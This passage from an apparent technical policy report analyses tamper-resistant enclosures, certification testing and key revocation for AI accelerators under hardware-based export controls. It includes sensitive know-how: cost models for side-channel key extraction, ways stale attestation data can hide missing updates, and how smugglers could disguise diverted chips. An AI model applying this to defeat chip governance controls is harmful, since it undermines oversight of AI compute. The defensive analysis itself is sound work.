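Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated how many readings such an enclosure needs if an attacker can learn some of them and see the correction data. In one practical scenario, 128-bit security required at least 459 readings, while the 2019 cover has 128. They showed that 1,400 would be enough even if the attacker destroyed only 18% of the readings, or 36% if the attacker could measure the rest more precisely. They also proved that earlier correction schemes could not reach the required security without leaking information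 about the key. A larger enclosure has room for more electrodes, so the shortage of readings may be easier to fix on a server tray than on a small card.

The battery-free design can protect an attestation key during months in a warehouse, and an inspector can test the enclosure by asking the device to sign a nonce. But Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key may take seconds, while a fast attack on a running device may require a response within milliseconds. The enclosure would therefore still need active sensors during operation. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator can't run without the encrypted data.

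### False alarms in a large cluster

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per accelerator per year sounds low. In a cluster of 100,000, it means

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 alarms a year,

or one every three or four days. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, the cluster would lose about 0.5% of them in five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept 1–2% in extra costs in typical cases, so the lost hardware alone might be tolerable. The interruptions could be worse. A 56-day training run on the entire cluster would have about 15 alarms. A run of the same length on 2,048 accelerators would have a 27% chance of at least one.

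This assumes that alarms occur independently. Suppose the cluster occupies ten halls, and each has a 1% chance per year of a cooling failure that sets off every sensor in it. The average number of alarms rises from 100 a year to about 1,100. That average is misleading, because in nine years out of ten there would be no such failure, and in the tenth the owner would lose 10,000 accelerators at once. The designer of a self-destructing enclosure should therefore worry more about shared causes, such as heat or a faulty firmware update, than about random sensor faults.

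False alarms can also conceal real attacks. If an owner's accelerators average 100 false alarms a year, chance alone would produce 120 or more in about 3% of years, so 20 extra alarms wouldn't prove tampering. If ten attacks set off alarms in a year with 100 false ones, only 9% of the alarms would be real. An owner could hide practice attacks on a few accelerators each year this way, but not the unlocking of thousands.

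A battery-free enclosure can also fail to derive the right key from undamaged electrodes. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one failure in a million or one in a billion attempts. If 100,000 accelerators each restarted once a day, there would be about 37 failures a year at the first target and about one every 27 years at the second. These failures are less serious than false alarms in a self-destructing enclosure, because the circuit can measure again if the cause was noise.

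### Getting heat, power and data through the wall

An IBM 4770 uses at most 23.44 watts. Nvidia's B200 accelerator uses up to 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much, and all of that power becomes heat that has to leave the enclosure.

The rise in temperature across a flat layer is

Δ*T* = *P*·*d* / (*k*·*A*),

where *P* is the heat flow, *d* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Take a plastic film 0.3 millimetres thick with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If 23.44 watts leave through 100 square centimetres of it, the film adds about 3.5 degrees. But if 1,200 watts have to pass through 16 square centimetres above an accelerator's silicon, the same film would add more than 1,100 degrees. A ceramic layer of the same thickness with a conductivity of 170 would add only 1.3 degrees, so a designer who wants the enclosure between the chip and its cooler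 needs a mesh in a material of that kind. (The areas and materials are illustrative.)

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let air or liquid through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metallised foam, which would block any straight path through them. Radio sensors could check that the foam's shape hadn't changed. Liquid pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Liquid could also circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop through an exchanger in the wall, which would leave no opening for a probe.

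Temperature sensors are harder to use in such a hot device. An accelerator may warm up by tens of degrees when a training run starts and cool down when it stops. A sensor that detects rapid changes must not trigger on these, but must still trigger when an attacker chills the memory to preserve its contents.

Power is easier to bring through the enclosure wall at a high voltage because the current is lower. Delivering 1,200 watts takes 1,500 amperes at 0.8 volts, a typical level for a processor's circuits, but only 25 amperes at 48 volts. The voltage regulators should therefore be inside the enclosure, which also keeps an attacker away from the chip's own supply. Maringer and Hiller consider it infeasible to extract a key from power measurements when the attacker can reach only the supply to the whole board.

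The enclosure also needs openings for data cables, and it can't protect data that leaves through them, so the accelerator has to encrypt outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that on an H100, encrypting all PCIe traffic to the wider data centre would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing capacity, encrypting NVLink traffic between accelerators about 3%, and encrypting memory traffic about 11%. The last figure is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load. Nvidia is already moving towards encrypted links for other reasons. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every data link among the 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a rack.

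### Repair and shipment

A sealed enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it, but accelerators break. Suppose 5% of them fail each year. A sealed rack of 72 would lose about 16 in five years, so it would have to start with 93 to have 72 left at the end. That adds 29% to the number of accelerators, more than even the 20% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept with high-level support. If only 1% failed each year, 76 would be enough. (Both failure rates are illustrative.)

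Spare accelerators are also easier to use in some systems than in others. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's NVL72 connects its accelerators through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google's TPU chips are connected in a grid, so a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

The other option is to let authorised technicians open the enclosure and register it again with a new key. *FORTRESS* (2021) proposes a life cycle for PUF-based security modules that includes re-registration and shipment. For an on-chip control, whoever can re-register an enclosure can also approve one that an attacker has opened. The manufacturer or regulator would therefore have to guard that power as carefully as an issuing key, and owners would depend on approved repair centres.

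An accelerator is most exposed during shipment, because it passes through several companies before anyone installs it. Immler and colleagues explain that vibration and extreme temperatures in transit make a battery-backed enclosure more likely to raise false alarms. A battery-free enclosure can travel with its power off, but it can't report an attack until someone switches it on, so the recipient should request a signed attestation on arrival. A smuggler can still divert an unopened accelerator, in which case the enclosure only protects the licence check that is supposed to make the accelerator useless.

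The enclosure also has to be in place before an attacker can reach the accelerator. If one company makes the accelerator and another adds the enclosure later, thieves can steal unprotected accelerators in transit between the two. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip-level enclosure has the advantage of being added early in the supply chain.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne compare boundaries of different sizes, from a single chip to an entire data centre. Larger boundaries are generally quicker to deploy because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator, and a casing built to standard tray or rack dimensions could serve several accelerator models. Smaller boundaries have less surface for an attacker to exploit, and breaching one exposes fewer accelerators.

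The earlier cost model quantifies the second point. If an unlocked accelerator gains the attacker $20,000, and everything inside a breached enclosure is easy to unlock, the breach has to cost at least $20,000 per accelerator inside to make the attack unprofitable. The last column of the table assumes one accelerator per board, four per tray and 72 per rack.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Minimum cost of a breach |
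|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | An attacker probably needs advanced tools, such as an ion beam | The manufacturer has to build it in, and it must conduct heat very well | $20,000 |
| Board | It protects the memory and voltage regulators too | It must fit each accelerator model | $20,000 |
| Tray | It can use standard server dimensions | One alarm may disable several accelerators | $80,000 |
| Rack | It is the quickest to adapt to new models | Repairs are frequent and the surface is large | $1.44 million |

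A larger enclosure can also make false alarms more damaging. Suppose every alarm disables all the accelerators inside the enclosure. If a rack of 72 accelerators had the same false-alarm rate as a single chip, 0.1% a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year on average with either design, but rack enclosures would lose them 72 at a time. If the rack needed 72 times as many sensors, each with the same chance of a false alarm, its rate would rise to about 7%, and the cluster would lose about 7,000 accelerators a year. Self-destruction is therefore more practical for a chip or board, while a rack is better suited to seals, cameras and alarms that call an inspector.

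The boundaries can also be combined. Petrie and Aarne suggest a chip-level enclosure inside a larger one, which would make it harder for an attacker to bring tools close to the chip. The outer layer could be a sealed rack that only shows evidence of tampering, so a technician who opens it for a repair doesn't destroy anything.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne treated an enclosure for AI accelerators as future work. The flexHEG prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use and doesn't test an enclosure. They proposed starting with a tamper-evident design that data centres could retrofit within 1 to 3 years, and estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. The project would include tests under realistic conditions and, ideally, attempts by outside experts to defeat the design.

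They think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device, which is *c* in the cost model. The published drilling tests don't provide this figure either, because they measured damage to the cover and not the labour, equipment or ruined devices that a successful attack would require.

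## Testing a design before relying on it

Drilling holes in an enclosure tests one part of a design against one kind of attack. A regulator needs similar evidence about the whole device, and two existing certification systems can provide some of it. Testing under the US standard FIPS 140-3 checks that a product has certain protections, while laboratories using the international Common Criteria attack the product and score how much effort the attacks take.

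### FIPS 140-3, level by level

FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A cryptographic module is the hardware, firmware or software that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary. An accredited laboratory tests the module for its manufacturer, and a joint US-Canadian programme reviews the result.

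The standard has four levels. The table gives each level's main physical requirements, as AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and the testing laboratory atsec (2019) describe them.

| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and visible evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets if someone tampers with a cover or door |
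| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure, plus protection against fault injection and abnormal conditions |

At Level 3, an attacker who cuts through the module's wall instead of opening its door has to get through strong material but might not trigger an alarm. Level 4 requires that cutting through the wall trigger the alarm too. It also requires the module to protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, whereas a Level 3 module can instead pass tests under those conditions. IBM's 4758 card reached the top level of an earlier edition of the standard.

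Even Level 4 may not be enough for an on-chip control. It requires a module to respond to tampering by erasing secrets, but a licence check needs no secret, so an accelerator might pass the test and still run after someone had broken into it. If a manufacturer drew the certified module's boundary around a small security processor, the circuit that halts the accelerator could also be outside that boundary, and an attacker could disable it without touching the module.

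Tests for side channels, such as power use and radio emissions, are similarly limited because the laboratory measures only at the module's boundary. An attacker who gets inside the enclosure may obtain a much clearer signal. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) specifies these tests for Levels 3 and 4. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021) proposed a revision of NIST's own test metrics, and NIST was still developing that revision in January 2025.

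None of the four levels specifies a minimum cost for a successful attack. NIST says the goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. It also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

### Scoring a key extraction

Common Criteria evaluations come closer to measuring how difficult an attack is. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, and equipment an attack requires. The laboratory scores the effort of finding the attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another device. It assumes that a different attacker repeats it, using complete instructions from the first.

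The hypothetical attack below is scored with the official table for smart cards. A team takes three months to extract a device key from an accelerator by measuring its radio emissions, and ruins 40 chips while learning how. A technician can then repeat the attack on another chip in four days. The design is public, and the equipment costs €100,000.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
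|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | 30 to 99 | 2 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 15 | | 10 |

The total is 25. If this is the easiest attack, the chip resists attackers of "moderate" potential, the rating for scores from 25 to 30. A "high" rating requires at least 31.

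The same resource can earn different points in the two phases. Specialised equipment earns three points for finding an attack and four for repeating it, while taking more than a month earns five points for finding it and eight for repeating it. A design therefore gets extra credit for making every repetition slow. If the technician needed less than an hour instead of four days, the total would fall to 21, which is only "enhanced-basic".

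If every accelerator shared the same master key, the design would score much lower, at 15, which is too low for any rating, even though the first extraction would be just as difficult. This is because, as a general rule, ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack that has already revealed a secret common to all the devices.

### What the score leaves out

Adding the scores for the two phases hides how much it costs to repeat an attack on many chips. An attack with 15 points for discovery and 10 for repetition gets the same total as one with 20 and 5, but the second may be much cheaper to use on 10,000 chips. The assessor should therefore see both scores, along with estimates in money and time for the earlier formula, *F* + *N*·*c*.

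In the example, one workstation would need 40,000 days to extract 10,000 keys. A hundred could finish in 400 days, using equipment costing €10 million. That is well within the $1 billion budget of the secret project that Petrie designs against, but the official score is the same whether the attacker has one workstation or a hundred.

Other assumptions suit smart cards better than accelerators. The guide assigns two points for needing forty samples, whether they are cards or accelerators, but forty accelerators would cost $600,000 at an illustrative $15,000 each. For a product made in large numbers, it treats an attack as impractical if finding it takes 2,000 samples. That many accelerators would cost $30 million, which a state could afford.

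ENISA also gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of its owner reporting it lost. An attack that takes a week is then useless to a thief. But an owner who is extracting the key from their own accelerator has no reason to report anything, so the attack may remain useful for as long as the chip is useful.

JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, a companion guide, covers hardware in protective enclosures and also scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it. It may be a better starting point for a sealed server, but someone would still have to adapt the scale to accelerators.

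Testing involves much less work than a state could put into an attack. According to ENISA, testing a new chip should take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. A hundred specialists working for a year would spend 1,200 person-months, 400 times as much. Laboratories can estimate how long a full attack would take without finishing it, but they cannot do this for a method that nobody has thought of. The guide describes its list of attacks as incomplete and encourages laboratories to look for others.

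### Certified products that failed

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues disclosed a flaw in software that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software generated RSA keys, which depend on secret prime numbers, but it chose the primes from a small set with a recognisable pattern. An attacker who had only the public key could calculate the private one. For a common key size, doing so would cost an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing.

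Products containing the software had passed Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 evaluations. The keys worked normally, and an attacker did not need to touch the chip, so physical protection would not have helped. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them. Breaking every card would have cost at least $15 billion, but a few forged identities might have done serious damage.

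Another Infineon flaw was of a kind that the evaluations were supposed to find. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed that he could extract a private signing key from the chip in a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. He did this by measuring the chip's radio emissions with equipment that cost about €10,000. An attacker would need to take the YubiKey and open it, but could then copy it. NinjaLab said the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations. Yubico, the manufacturer, had already replaced the faulty code in new devices but could not update the old ones.

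Certification is still useful despite these failures. An evaluation can find common weaknesses before a product goes on sale, and the YubiKey attack required physical access and considerable skill. But a certificate is evidence only about particular tests on a particular product. It can't rule out flaws in the surrounding system, such as the banking software on IBM's 4758, or attacks the manufacturer excluded, such as TEE.fail.

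### Independent laboratories and public prizes

O'Gara and colleagues regard protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. A laboratory testing this protection needs spare accelerators, design documents and enough time to develop new attacks. The manufacturer should also supply what ENISA calls "open samples", special devices that can run test software or let an evaluator bypass some protections. An evaluator can use them to find weak spots without destroying a chip at every attempt. The laboratory then has to estimate what an attack developed this way would cost someone with only ordinary chips.

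The regulator will rely on the test results, so it should choose and pay the laboratory. Under a treaty, each state could send its own testing team. Government laboratories could try attacks that commercial laboratories can't afford, but they might be reluctant to reveal their best methods.

CNAS recommends that governments set up programmes to red-team systems, in which experts attack a system as an adversary would, and to reward people who report flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security features of today's AI chips. It also proposes that export licences depend on a chip's security features and destination, so that governments can rely on a control in easier settings before harder ones.

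Raspberry Pi's contest for its RP2350 microcontroller produced several successful attacks within months. But that chip costs about a dollar, and few researchers can afford to ruin 40 accelerators. If developing an attack took $600,000 worth of chips, the regulator would learn very little about the chip's security from an unclaimed $100,000 prize. The organiser should therefore provide the hardware and record how much effort the contestants made. Contestants also need the legal protection that Niels Ferguson lacked when he broke HDCP.

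### Tests at full power and heat

An accelerator's protections have to work both when it draws over a kilowatt and after its workload stops and it cools down. The laboratory should try to inject faults and measure side channels in both conditions, because leakage may be easier to measure on an idle chip, while a hot chip may be closer to the point where its circuits make errors.

The same tests should measure false alarms. Suppose a manufacturer claims that each accelerator raises a false alarm with a probability of 0.1% per year. If that were the true rate, the chance of seeing no alarms in 3,000 accelerator-years would be

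0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A test with no alarms would therefore have to cover about 3,000 accelerators for a year, or 12,000 for three months, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. A laboratory with ten accelerators can't establish this. The manufacturer could instead run the sensors in a working data centre with the self-destruct mechanism disconnected. Even then, a three-month trial in winter might miss a cooling problem that sets off thousands of alarms in summer.

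### Proving small circuits correct

Ordinary tests can't try every input to a licence check. Trying the 128-bit nonces alone, at a billion per second, would take about 10²² years. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a given property for every possible input. An engineer might try to prove that Petrie's security block never operates with an allowance of zero, and that only a valid signature on the current nonce can raise the allowance.

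A whole accelerator is far too complex for such a proof, but a security block with about 9,000 logic gates is a more realistic target. A proof would be especially worthwhile for the embedded off-switch, because any error in the block's design would be present in every copy of the block.

A proof covers only the properties that someone specified. A proof that Infineon's software always generated working RSA keys would not have revealed the problem, because the keys did work. The specification also had to require that the primes be unpredictable. A proof about a circuit's logic also doesn't normally cover a voltage disturbance that makes the circuit depart from that logic, so the laboratory still has to attack the finished chip.

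### Looking for hidden alterations

A correct design doesn't protect a chip that someone altered in the factory. To check for alterations, an inspector can remove the layers of a finished chip, photograph them with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design files. In 2023, a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this on four chips, after colleagues had introduced 40 small differences between the chips and their design files. The comparison found 37 and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million logic cells.

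An H100 has much smaller features than any of those chips. At the earlier illustrative rate of four weeks per chip, one microscope would need 23 years to image a sample of 300. If the security circuits occupied 1% of the die, imaging only those would take 85 days, but it would miss an alteration elsewhere on the chip, such as a new path that bypasses the check.

If a saboteur changes the pattern used to print the circuits, every chip made from it has the same alteration, so inspecting a few may be enough to find it. Finding changes made only to selected chips requires a larger sample. In both cases, the inspector should choose the chips at random from those ready for delivery, since a manufacturer that chose them could supply unaltered ones. The inspector also needs a trustworthy design to compare them with, because images of a sabotaged chip can match a sabotaged design file. Some alterations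 are nearly invisible even under an electron microscope.

### Open and secret designs

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs to be open source, so that other parties can check for hidden surveillance, remote control and deliberate weaknesses. A state is unlikely to install hardware that could disable its data centres and whose design only a rival has seen. Publishing the design also lets more people look for unintentional mistakes. Infineon's key-generation method was secret, and outsiders found its flaw only after noticing patterns in the keys.

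But errors can go unnoticed in open designs too. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed secrets on web servers, remained in the public code of the OpenSSL encryption library for two years. Publishing a design also saves attackers the work of reconstructing it.

The Common Criteria scale assigns points for that work. ENISA gives no points for knowledge of a public design, but six if finding the attack requires "critical" information that the developer restricts to a few teams. Restricting the design like this would raise the accelerator's score from 25 to 31, and its rating from moderate to high, without any change to its circuits. Thiebeauld (2015) gives a similar key extraction 17 points for discovery and 9 for repetition, and 6 of the total of 26 are for critical knowledge. Publishing that design would remove those 6 points and lower its rating on the current scale from moderate to basic.

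Keeping a design secret usually adds no points to the difficulty rating for repeating an attack, because the first attacker can pass on whatever others need. In the cost model, secrecy raises *F*, the one-time cost of discovering the attack, but not *c*, the cost of repeating it on each chip. If secrecy added $20 million to the cost of discovery, an attacker would pay an extra $2,000 per chip to unlock 10,000 chips, but $200 per chip to unlock 100,000. That added cost could disappear if the design leaked or if the attacker were a state that had helped make the chip.

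A reasonable compromise is to publish the licence protocol, the security circuits and their firmware, and keep the rest of the accelerator proprietary. Petrie and Aarne suggest open-source blocks of this kind. They note that spreading security hardware throughout a chip makes it harder to disable but also harder to audit. Auditors would still need to see how the public blocks connect to the rest of the chip, perhaps by examining confidential files on the manufacturer's premises.

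Keeping the design secret can delay an attacker, but nobody should count on it for a chip that has to last five years. The security assessment should assume that the attacker has the complete design and lacks only the keys.

### Evidence to demand

Before accepting a claim that an on-chip control is tamper-resistant, an assessor should ask for:

1. A security target that names the attackers, their budgets, the number of chips they must not unlock and how long the protection must last.
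2. A diagram showing that the tested boundary includes the keys, the licence check, the meter and the circuit that stops the accelerator.
3. The full laboratory report, not just the certificate, with the date, the edition of the standard, and the exact hardware and firmware tested. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025) lists new guidance on reusing physical test evidence, so the assessor should check whether any results come from another product.
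4. Separate estimates of the cost of finding each attack and of repeating it, including ruined chips and the time a practised team would need.
5. An attack score that gives no credit for keeping the design secret.
6. Results of side-channel and fault tests on idle and fully loaded accelerators, with the enclosure both closed and breached.
7. The number of false alarms, the number of accelerator-years observed, and the temperatures and workloads covered.
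8. Any formal proofs, with the properties they establish and the physical attacks they leave out.
9. Images of randomly selected chips, with a record of who chose them, what share of each die the inspector examined and which design files served for comparison.
10. A record of failed as well as successful attacks, showing the people, time, equipment and samples involved.
11. A list of every attack the evaluation excluded, and the guards, inspections or other measures that are supposed to prevent it.

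## Recovering after a key or chip is compromised

Even a well-tested control may fail during a chip's useful life of about five years. The issuer then has to notice the break, identify the affected chips, revoke their keys, update the chips, and replace any that can't be updated. How much of this is possible depends largely on what the maker built into the chips.

### Noticing the break

One sign of a copied device key is the same device identity responding from two distant places at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) examined 72 applications that use Intel's SGX enclaves and found 14 vulnerable to an owner who runs several copies of the same program and shows different users different histories. A counter that only goes up can block a return to old data, but it doesn't prevent this attack because every copy can be up to date. A licence server should therefore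 check for duplicates as well as for old licence numbers.

Another sign is more usage than one chip could produce. In the earlier example, a licence lasts one chip almost eight days. If a chip number has used up its licence after four days, either the meter is wrong or at least two chips are sharing the number.

A chip that goes silent is harder to interpret, because it may have been smuggled or may simply have broken or gone into storage. Suppose 1% of honest owners' chips break or go into storage each year (an illustrative figure). In a data centre with 10,000 chips, about eight would then go silent each month. The regulator would investigate if 2,000 went silent in one month, but a smuggler who removed two a month could easily pass them off as breakdowns and would have taken 120 chips after five years.

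All these signs depend on messages from the chip, so a chip that stays offline shows none of them. If its owner has bypassed the licence check or has a stolen issuing key, the chip never needs to contact the issuer again. The regulator may have to rely on other evidence, such as a key published online or the prices of smuggled chips. If unlicensed chips start selling for nearly as much as licensed ones, buyers probably expect to be able to unlock them.

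The key may also have been stolen long before the first sign of theft. After TEE.fail, Elod, a customer, pointed out on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* that someone could copy a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it. The issuer should therefore treat the key as compromised from the time the theft first became possible, and doubt every report signed with it since.

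### Finding out which chips it affects

To find the affected chips, the issuer needs a record of each chip's keys, firmware and circuit version. Intel's older attestation method for SGX deliberately hid which processor had signed a report. It revealed only the processor's group, meaning its design and its version of microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. This protected owners' privacy, but verifiers couldn't use the reports to detect one identity being used in two places.

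Even the groups were hard to use in an emergency. When the blockchain Secret Network had to exclude vulnerable processors in 2022, Intel had not published which group numbers belonged to them. The SGX.Fail researchers had to work with Intel and the network to compile the list. An accelerator maker could prepare such a list in advance.

### Revoking keys

A revocation list names the chips or certificates that verifiers should refuse. It can be small, since 10,000 chip numbers of 16 bytes each take up 160 kilobytes. Making sure that every verifier has the current list is harder. If the data centre under inspection supplies the list, it can supply an outdated one. The issuer should therefore sign each list and give it a number and an expiry date.

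Short-lived certificates remove the need to distribute revocation lists. The issuer certifies each chip's public key for a week at a time and stops renewing the certificate if it learns that someone has copied the matching private key. A verifier would then accept the stolen key for at most another week, compared with up to a year for annual certificates. Weekly renewal for a million chips means issuing fewer than two certificates per second on average. But until the issuer notices the theft, the thief can use the copied key to request renewals.

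Revoking a device key affects only whether others trust the chip. To stop the chip from working, the issuer must also refuse to issue its next licence, which works only if the chip still needs a licence to run.

### Updating the firmware

If a firmware flaw caused the compromise, the chip maker has to fix it and get owners to install the fix. Expiring licences make the update easier to enforce, because the issuer can announce a deadline after which it grants licences only to chips that attest to running the new version. A chip that hasn't updated stops when its current licence runs out. This doesn't work on a chip whose owner is already using the flaw to run without licences.

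The chip also needs rollback protection, which blocks a return to the flawed version. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains that Intel's processors also apply this protection to microcode, using a security version number on each update. The chip may need new keys as well, because someone who copied its old key could otherwise pose as the updated chip. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes a service that automatically replaces the keys after such an update to the company's management processor.

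Blocking old firmware is risky if the new firmware is faulty, because owners can't go back to a version that worked. Intel planned to enforce a set of SGX updates from July 2022, but postponed this after they caused problems on some products, aiming instead to start by April 2023. A maker can reduce the risk by distributing an update first and raising the minimum version only after the update has worked on many chips. Until then, a dishonest owner can still load the old, vulnerable version.

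The update check can itself be faulty. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode signatures, which allowed malicious microcode to be loaded. The flaw was disclosed in February 2025. A maker that relies on updates for recovery therefore needs to test the update check as thoroughly as the licence check.

### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

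The best measurements of how slow such a recovery can be come from Intel's SGX. SGX is designed to protect against a malicious operating system, so Intel delivered the necessary updates through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Each computer or motherboard manufacturer had to adapt and release them for its own products.

SGX.Fail analysed about 173,000 microcode updates from six manufacturers and measured how quickly the manufacturers fixed six SGX flaws. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw's disclosure to offer the fix for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix, and they don't measure when owners installed it. An earlier study cited in the paper found that 78.8% of flaws in ordinary software had a fix by the day they became public.

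Intel's attestation service was even slower to reject vulnerable machines. Intel disclosed a group of flaws on 9 August 2022, but two months later the service still rated affected machines as fully trusted. Intel had planned to change this by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the team reported its findings, Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

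The team used this gap to take Secret Network's shared key from a server that still passed attestation. The network responded by blocking new registrations, excluding the vulnerable groups of processors and moving to a new key. The new key could protect only later transactions.

Updating has become easier since then. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, operators can now install many fixes without a new BIOS, and some without restarting the machine. But several of the fixes disclosed in August 2025 still required a BIOS update on some server processors.

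Verifiers can now ask Intel for reference data that enforces new fixes from the day of disclosure. By default, they get data that is 12 months behind, so fixes disclosed on 10 February 2026 won't be enforced until 10 February 2027. That delay is more than three times the 112 days that the first machines had in 2022.

An infrastructure provider can also deceive a verifier with an older set of reference data. Fortanix's *Act Now Recent Security Changes to Intel Remote Attestation* explains that valid sets used to be at most six weeks apart, but Intel extended this to six months in March 2024 and to 12 months that November. A provider could put off security updates for a year and give its customers the older set, which would not reveal the missing updates. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, says it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. Intel has since let verifiers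 request the data for a particular round of fixes by number, so a careful verifier can insist on a recent one.

### The verifier's dilemma

Intel waits to declare machines out of date because, as it warns in its technical guidance, doing so immediately could deny service to a large share of a verifier's users. If it had rejected unpatched machines on day 52, owners would have had no update to install for half of the median manufacturer's products. But waiting lets attackers keep using the flaw, and they can use a key taken from one machine to vouch for any number of others.

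Suppose a flaw affects a product line of one million accelerators, and smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them and can disguise them with forged reports (both figures are illustrative). If the issuer revokes the entire line, it disrupts 499 chips belonging to honest owners for every diverted one. If it waits a year, the diverted chips can do 730,000 chip-days of work, enough for six training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3, which used about 115,000 chip-days.

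The issuer can treat chips differently. It could immediately refuse new registrations, give chips without the update shorter licences, and exempt data centres where inspectors have recently counted the chips. Verifiers can make similar distinctions. Intel, for example, describes a policy that checks a machine's status, the date of its last accepted update and the advisories that still apply to it. SGX.Fail also recommends giving small groups of users different keys, so that revoking one key affects fewer people.

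More detailed rules create more opportunities for mistakes. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* (2025), Scott_R_Intel admitted that Intel's service had been "over-enforcing" since mid-May. When verifiers requested the strictest data, the service required a BIOS update for some machines that should have needed only a simpler update. The same mistake in a licence server could stop honest owners' accelerators, so owners need a quick way to appeal and enough time left on their current licences to use it.

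### Faults that no update can repair

Some faults are permanent. If an attacker learns a root key stored in a chip's fuses, as happened with the wrapping key in Intel's Gemini Lake processors, the maker can't overwrite it. The maker also can't correct the read-only code that runs first when a chip starts, because that code decides which updates to trust.

A wrong public key wired into the circuits is just as permanent. If an engineer mistyped the key, no licence would work, and the factory would probably notice when the first chips failed to run. If the engineer wired in a key meant for testing, every test would pass, but anyone with the matching private key, perhaps on an old laptop, could license all the chips.

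Some Nvidia Tegra chips released before 2016 had a flaw in their read-only start-up code that let someone with physical access run unverified code, according to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*. One of them, the Tegra X1, was the processor in Nintendo's Switch games console. According to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*, Nintendo had shipped around 15 million consoles, all of them vulnerable, when the researcher Katherine Temkin and her team published the flaw in April 2018.

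The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the start-up code could accept small patches in the factory but none afterwards. NDTV's *Nintendo Switch Hacked and Nintendo May Not Be Able to Patch It* added that the console's existing software couldn't detect use of the flaw. Nintendo later sold consoles with a corrected chip. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reported that the correction was in fuses set at the factory, so it did not fix consoles already sold.

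Temkin nevertheless defended making the code unchangeable. In Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles*, she argued that if the code could be patched after sale, someone with a powerful enough attack could install their own patch. The best answer for an accelerator is probably to keep the read-only code short enough that engineers have a realistic chance of proving it correct, and to put everything else in firmware that the maker can update.

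When an update can't repair a chip, the issuer can stop trusting its reports, send inspectors or replace it. Replacing a million accelerators at an illustrative $15,000 each would cost $15 billion, and the new ones would take time to design and manufacture. The maker would also have to collect and destroy the old chips, which could otherwise end up with smugglers, but it would get back only those whose owners cooperated.

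Makers also stop issuing security updates for chips as they age. Intel ends general security updates for a processor on a set date, after which it may offer them for a fee. Intel later stops assessing the processor for flaws and no longer gives it a positive attestation result under the newest reference data. A regulator that needs a control to last five years should therefore require the maker to support the chip for at least that long.

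### One million chips

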